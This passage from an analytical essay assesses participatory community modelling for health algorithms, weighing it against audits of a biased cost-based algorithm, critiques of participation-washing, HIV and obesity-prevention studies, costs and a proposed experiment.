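The remaining policy was a publicity campaign about successful treatment, which the modellers represented by having people remember good experiences for 8 years instead of 5. After 20 years it had raised treatment only slightly more than the screening campaign had, but trust had risen much more and treatment was still increasing. After another 20 simulated years, 5% more Black Americans received treatment.

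A small calculation, again with invented numbers, helps to explain the effect on trust. Suppose a community has 100 good experiences and 100 deaths a year. If people remember something for T years on average, they forget a fraction 1/T of the stock each year, and the stock is steady when forgetting equals the inflow:

stock ÷ T = inflow, so stock = inflow × T.

Good memories therefore settle at 100 × 5 = 500 and memories of deaths at 100 × 10 = 1,000. Only one third of all memories are good, even though good and bad events are equally common. If people remember good experiences for 8 years, good memories gradually rise to 800 out of 1,800, or 44%. Five years after the campaign begins, the share is about 39%.

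Better care could also raise the share to 44% if it cut deaths from 100 a year to about 62, with good experiences still lasting 5 years in memory. This calculation leaves out the full model's feedback from trust to treatment and deaths, but it shows that trust can rise either because fewer people die or because people hear more about successes. The second route is troubling if the algorithm still misses more Black patients, because the campaign would encourage them to trust a system that serves them worse.

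### How far the model can be trusted

Kuhlberg and colleagues modelled a generic illness, so they had no real trend to reproduce and started the simulation in equilibrium. They used published data where they could, but other values, such as how long people remember deaths, came from discussion. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how modellers represent trust. The figures of 2% and 5% therefore follow from the group's assumptions and are not forecasts. The illusion about accuracy depends less on these assumptions, because it will arise wherever one group's missed diagnoses are discovered much less often than another's.

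Prabhakaran and Martin overstate the result when they write that the process "identified" memories of deaths and bad experiences as drivers of whether people seek treatment. Participants proposed this theory and the organisers built it into the model, so the simulation could show the theory's consequences but not whether it was true. The project also did not compare trust with other causes. Insurance coverage and the availability of treatment were fixed inputs that none of the three policies changed. The model also left out the quality of treatment, which is odd because the distrust it modelled was caused by poor care.

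Checking the theory against records would be difficult because, as Kuhlberg and colleagues point out, the discrimination they wanted to study also affects the data. Researchers could still test parts of it, for example by following patients after a missed diagnosis to see who returns.

The model also assumes that, under the data-collection policy, developers monitor how the algorithm performs in use and keep improving it. Kuhlberg and colleagues call this "optimistic at best", since a company may instead build an algorithm to a fixed standard and use it until something better replaces it.

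Neither their paper nor Martin's later account, *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (2023), reports that the project changed any health product. Martin calls the project's causal theories "a first step", but says another Google unit used his team's wider approach to reduce bias in software that detects toxic comments. He also describes the health project as an attempt to explain why training data from marginalised groups is scarce, with building trust as the main way to increase screening and so produce more data. This description returns some of the focus to the algorithm, although the participants had deliberately shifted it to the people who needed treatment.

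The project's biggest gap is that it did not test whether a group using CBSD would have rejected cost as a label. The cost algorithm, the article's main example, failed because its developers chose a bad proxy for need. The calls dealt instead with a diagnostic algorithm that already had the right target, the presence of an illness, but too little data to detect it equally well in everyone. Kuhlberg and colleagues left proxy variables to future work.

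## Would audits do as well, and does participation change outcomes?

Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the cost algorithm by comparing its scores with health records, and a new label removed most of the bias in a test on the manufacturer's data. Neither step required a community model. This is the main reason to think that audits, which test a model's predictions against real outcomes and compare the results across groups, could do the job Prabhakaran and Martin want communities to do.

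Outside researchers can audit a model using patients' data, recorded outcomes and the model's predictions. They don't need its code, which companies often keep secret. An audit also measures how large a problem is.

Audit techniques are also improving. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, published in November 2026, Bernardo Modenesi and colleagues audited 48,784 artificial records that imitate those in the Obermeyer study. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many active chronic conditions each patient would have. On average, the predictions looked almost perfect, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed.

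Modenesi and colleagues then sorted the records into five groups with similar predictors of illness, without using race or sex. In the sickest group, which held about a third of the records, the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions. It overestimated illness in the other four, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

The groups also help to explain the racial gap. The sickest group included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records, and the score underestimated illness in both sets of patients. Within that group, it underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A developer who corrected the score for very sick people in general would leave this difference in place.

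The researchers isolated the effect of the label by training one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. The cost model underestimated Black patients' illness, relative to White patients', by 0.47 conditions more than the health model did. It also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error the health model did not make. Public debate over the algorithm had been about race, so an audit can evidently find errors that nobody has complained about.

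Prabhakaran and Martin can reply that an auditor must first choose the right outcome to test. For the cost algorithm, that was illness rather than cost. Modenesi and colleagues concede that an audit can't detect bias in the recorded outcome, and that their own audit worked only because a better outcome was available.

They can also reply that audits usually come after design, when changes are harder. This reply is less convincing because a developer with past records can train models on several labels and compare them before release, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their experiments.

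Missing records are harder to avoid. Even the better label leaves out undiagnosed illness, so it understates the needs of people who seldom get care. Some groups are also too small to audit. In a separate test on intensive care data, Modenesi and colleagues could not compare Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals. People in these groups can still tell a developer what is missing, so participation could help decide what an audit should measure.

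### Participation without power

Other critics agree that affected people should be involved but doubt that an invitation from a company gives them any influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Much participation is unpaid work that people may not know they are doing. For example, web users who label pictures to prove they are human help train image-recognition software. In consultation, designers ask people for their views in short projects, without a lasting commitment to include them. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Martin and colleagues when they introduce consultation, though Martin and colleagues presumably wanted participation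 to go further than that.

Consultation can also be done for show. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and Sloane and colleagues warn that experts may hold them without considering what residents recommend. The developer can then present the workshop as evidence that residents consented. Companies also have a reason to keep participation shallow, because they want to sell a product in new places without paying for new consultation in each. The critics doubt that ML products made under these pressures can be truly just.

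Prabhakaran took up much of this criticism two years later as a co-author of *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). The paper still favours participation, but it quotes the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It also argues that exercises run by private organisations cannot replace democratic politics. One passage lists joint problem formulation among "public consultation methods", a more modest description than the December article's "co-create solutions".

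In one of Prabhakaran and Martin's examples, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech-recognition tools. They kept the recordings from companies and insisted that anything built with them directly benefit Māori people. They had the power to refuse because they controlled recordings that companies wanted, whereas participants in a modelling workshop have little left to withhold once they have explained what they know.

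Prabhakaran and Martin can answer that CBSD treats people as modellers. Gatzweiler, Antonaccio and Rutirasiri (2023) support this reply in *A Constructive Approach to Participatory Computerised Modelling*. They watched an exercise on disease outbreaks in which the organisers used participants mainly as a source of data and left the modelling to specialists. They share Sloane and colleagues' concerns but name CBSD as a better approach. A group that understands its own model could also take it to a regulator or a journalist if a company ignored it.

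This describes the method at its best, but in the Data for Black Lives project the organisers did most of the modelling. Learning to model also doesn't give participants a say in the final choice of label. To answer the critics, a company would have to pay participants, publish their model, and either respond to it in writing or let them block a launch.

### Do participants catch errors that experts miss?

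The Data for Black Lives participants changed the subject of their model during a single call, but nobody checked whether experts would have done the same. A project in Louisiana allows a rough comparison. In *Building models, building capacity*, Sendak, Young and colleagues (2025) review participatory ML in HIV prevention and describe this project, their own attempt to predict who could benefit from PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. Clinicians had helped build earlier models of this kind, but the developers of those models reported minimal patient involvement.

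The Louisiana team held two focus groups with 12 members from each of two community organisations, and interviewed 12 clinicians on the same topics. The community members disliked reducing a person's risk to one number. They wanted someone they trusted to discuss their risk with them and explain which factors had raised it. The clinicians worried about extra work and too many alerts, and suggested that nurses and medical assistants, not doctors, should be the main users.

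The team revised its plans for how staff would use the tool, but it could not use many of the variables the focus groups proposed, such as housing stability and partners' behaviour, because medical records did not capture them well. Sendak and colleagues concluded that communities should be involved earlier, when health systems decide what to record.

Patients and clinicians noticed different things, which supports Prabhakaran and Martin's argument. But their advice concerned the model's inputs and use, and the paper reports no change to the model's label. The model was still in development, so there were no results on whether it improved care.

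Clinicians can also name social causes. *Enhancing AI-Based Clinical Interventions through Community-Based System Dynamics* (2025) describes workshops in which 25 clinicians from several disciplines learned to draw causal loop diagrams. The clinicians themselves identified mistrust, social conditions, provider bias and burnout as causes of unequal care. Mistrust was also central to the Data for Black Lives model. The workshop results are preliminary, with no comparison group, and they don't show what patients would have added.

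People with local experience don't always start from a structural explanation either. Greer, Nevels and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Community-based System Dynamics to promote child health equity*, interviewed ten members of a Milwaukee health coalition before and after six months of CBSD activities. Nine of the 13 participants in the activities were Black, and most had degrees. The interviewees' attention moved from individual behaviour towards structural racism and economic inequality. The method may have helped them see more, or they may have picked up the facilitators' views, but without a control group we can't tell which from the interviews.

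Following participants' advice can also lower a model's measured accuracy. In a pilot at three health centres, covered in the review by Sendak and colleagues, developers changed an HIV model to flag everyone who met clinicians' traditional criteria, as well as those with high scores. The change produced more false alarms, but the developers expected clinicians to trust and use the system more. Greater use may justify the false alarms, since even an accurate tool can't help patients if clinicians ignore it, but researchers would have to count prescriptions or infections to find out.

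### Trials of community modelling

Prabhakaran and Martin cite a 2006 article by Jack Homer and Gary Hirsch as evidence of CBSD's successes. The article is about system dynamics in public health generally, mainly the simulation of chronic disease, and is not an evaluation of CBSD.

Better evidence comes from two randomised trials in Victoria, Australia, that used community modelling to prevent childhood obesity. In WHO STOPS, researchers randomly assigned five of ten communities to start in 2015, and the other five served as controls until 2019. Local leaders drew a causal loop diagram in three workshops, and their communities then chose actions such as healthier school canteens and safer walking routes. The planned main outcome was the share of schoolchildren with obesity, according to *Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity*.

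In the later trial, RESPOND, researchers trained local health staff to run the workshops. The table shows the differences between intervention and control communities, with 95% confidence intervals. The weight measure is body mass index adjusted for age and sex, and lower is better here. Quality of life is scored from 0 to 100.

| Trial and period | Weight measure | Quality of life |
| --- | --- | --- |
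| WHO STOPS, 2015–2017 | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) | +2.3 (0.0 to 4.6) |
| WHO STOPS, 2015–2019 | +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.3) |
| RESPOND, 2019–2022 | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | +9.9, boys only (5.5 to 14.2) |

The WHO STOPS figures come from Le, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies*. Neither trial had a statistically significant effect on weight. The gain in quality of life in WHO STOPS was smaller than 4.5 points, the smallest clinically meaningful change according to Jacobs, Strugnell and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a community-based intervention on weight, weight-related behaviours*. The gain arose because scores fell in the control communities and held steady in the intervention communities.

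The boys' gain in RESPOND was much larger, but the pandemic interrupted the programme, and only 31 of 112 schools took part in both rounds of measurement. Allender, Gaskin and colleagues (2024), in *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes*, conclude that RESPOND "had positive effects" on weight, which is too strong because their interval for that effect includes zero.

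If a method is meant to reduce unfairness, it matters whether its effects differ by income. Jacobs and colleagues found that the effect of WHO STOPS on children's physical activity was 22.5 percentage points larger in better-off schools than in poorer ones, although the trial was too small to test such differences reliably. For weight, however, Le and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of seven community programmes, including WHO STOPS, in which poorer children benefited more.

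These trials are only indirect evidence about algorithms. The researchers compared community modelling with no programme, so even a clear success would not have shown that communities do better than experts. The modellers were mostly local leaders and agency staff, and ideas from a workshop can fail in many ways before they affect a child's weight. A developer could act on a warning about a label far more directly. The trials are therefore weak evidence against Prabhakaran and Martin's proposal, but they don't support the claim that CBSD has a record of improving health.

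### Do companies act on what they hear?

Evidence from companies is limited. The abstract of *Applying Community Based System Dynamics (CBSD) during the Product Development Process*, a 2021 talk, mentions no product or result. Martin's example of toxic-comment software involved his team's wider approach rather than CBSD specifically.

Companies seem to listen to users when they profit from it. Birhane and colleagues note that large American firms adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save time and money. A company could also have had a commercial reason to prefer the avoidable-cost label, but it would have needed data, not only patients' testimony, to see this.

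Outside pressure can also work. Sendak and colleagues describe how people with HIV taught themselves trial design and drug regulation, organised, and won seats at the US National Institutes of Health and at drug companies, where they influenced which drugs researchers pursued. They had their own organisations, which people recruited for a few workshops usually lack.

Sendak and colleagues therefore want funders or the law to require participation. Their project began in response to a federal HIV programme that required it, and a five-year grant gave them time to change their plans. But the building-permit workshops show that organisations can comply without listening. A useful rule would also require a company to publish the advice it received and explain how it responded.

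### What it would cost

Martin and colleagues left open in 2020 whether CBSD could work at scale. WHO STOPS gives some idea of what that would cost. Le and colleagues estimated, in 2026 Australian dollars, that the workshops cost A$75,728 per community, or A$91,787 including the value of community members' time. Measuring children at the start cost A$38,900. Setting up a local organisation to support the work cost A$268,277, which brought the government's total to A$382,905 per community over two years.

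At those prices, workshops in 100 communities would cost about A$7.6 million, or 76 cents per patient for a product applied to 10 million patients. Adding two years of local support would raise the total to about A$34 million, or A$3.44 per patient. A hospital building a model for 5,000 patients would pay about A$15 per patient for workshops in one community. Large companies could probably afford the method, but small developers might struggle to. Workshops about algorithms may cost more or less than workshops about obesity.

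Participatory projects face difficulties besides money. One WHO STOPS community carried out 86 actions over two years, but another carried out only nine after staff changes and natural disasters. Allender and colleagues report that early improvements in children's weight reversed when researchers reduced their support. In RESPOND, they had trained local staff partly to avoid this dependence on researchers.

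A company working with 100 communities would also have to reconcile 100 models. Hayward, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Tools and analytic techniques to synthesise community knowledge in CBPR*, tested an online tool for people to draw their own diagrams, and then merged the diagrams into a smaller summary. This could save money, but merging diagrams afterwards gives people less chance to argue about why they differ.

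Sendak and colleagues would instead spread the participatory process and let each place build its own tool. *Engaging communities, modeling systems*, on maternal health in Texas, includes a plan to share agendas and recruitment templates, which is a practical step in that direction. Local tools make sense for questions such as who should tell a patient about their HIV risk. But the flaw in the cost label was national, so a warning from one community could have helped patients across the country.

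### A test of whether participants catch more

Birhane and colleagues point out that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are hard to measure. Researchers could much more easily measure whether a group spots a bad label, and they could test this with an experiment.

To test whether participation improves on audits, researchers would prepare design plans for several health algorithms, some with a flawed label and some with a sound one. They would leave out the well-known algorithm that used cost as a proxy for health need, since teams might already know its flaw. They would then randomly assign development teams to work alone, with specialists in unequal access to care, with patients in an ordinary focus group, or with patients using community-based system dynamics (CBSD). Every team would get the same time, budget and data, including several outcomes it could use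 to audit a model. Assessors who did not know the assignments would count the flaws each team found and the false alarms it raised, then test the chosen labels on health records the teams had not seen.

If 30% of teams working alone found a given flaw and 60% of those using CBSD did, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing CBSD with the specialists would show whether affected people add knowledge that experts lack, and comparing it with the focus groups would show whether the modelling is worthwhile.
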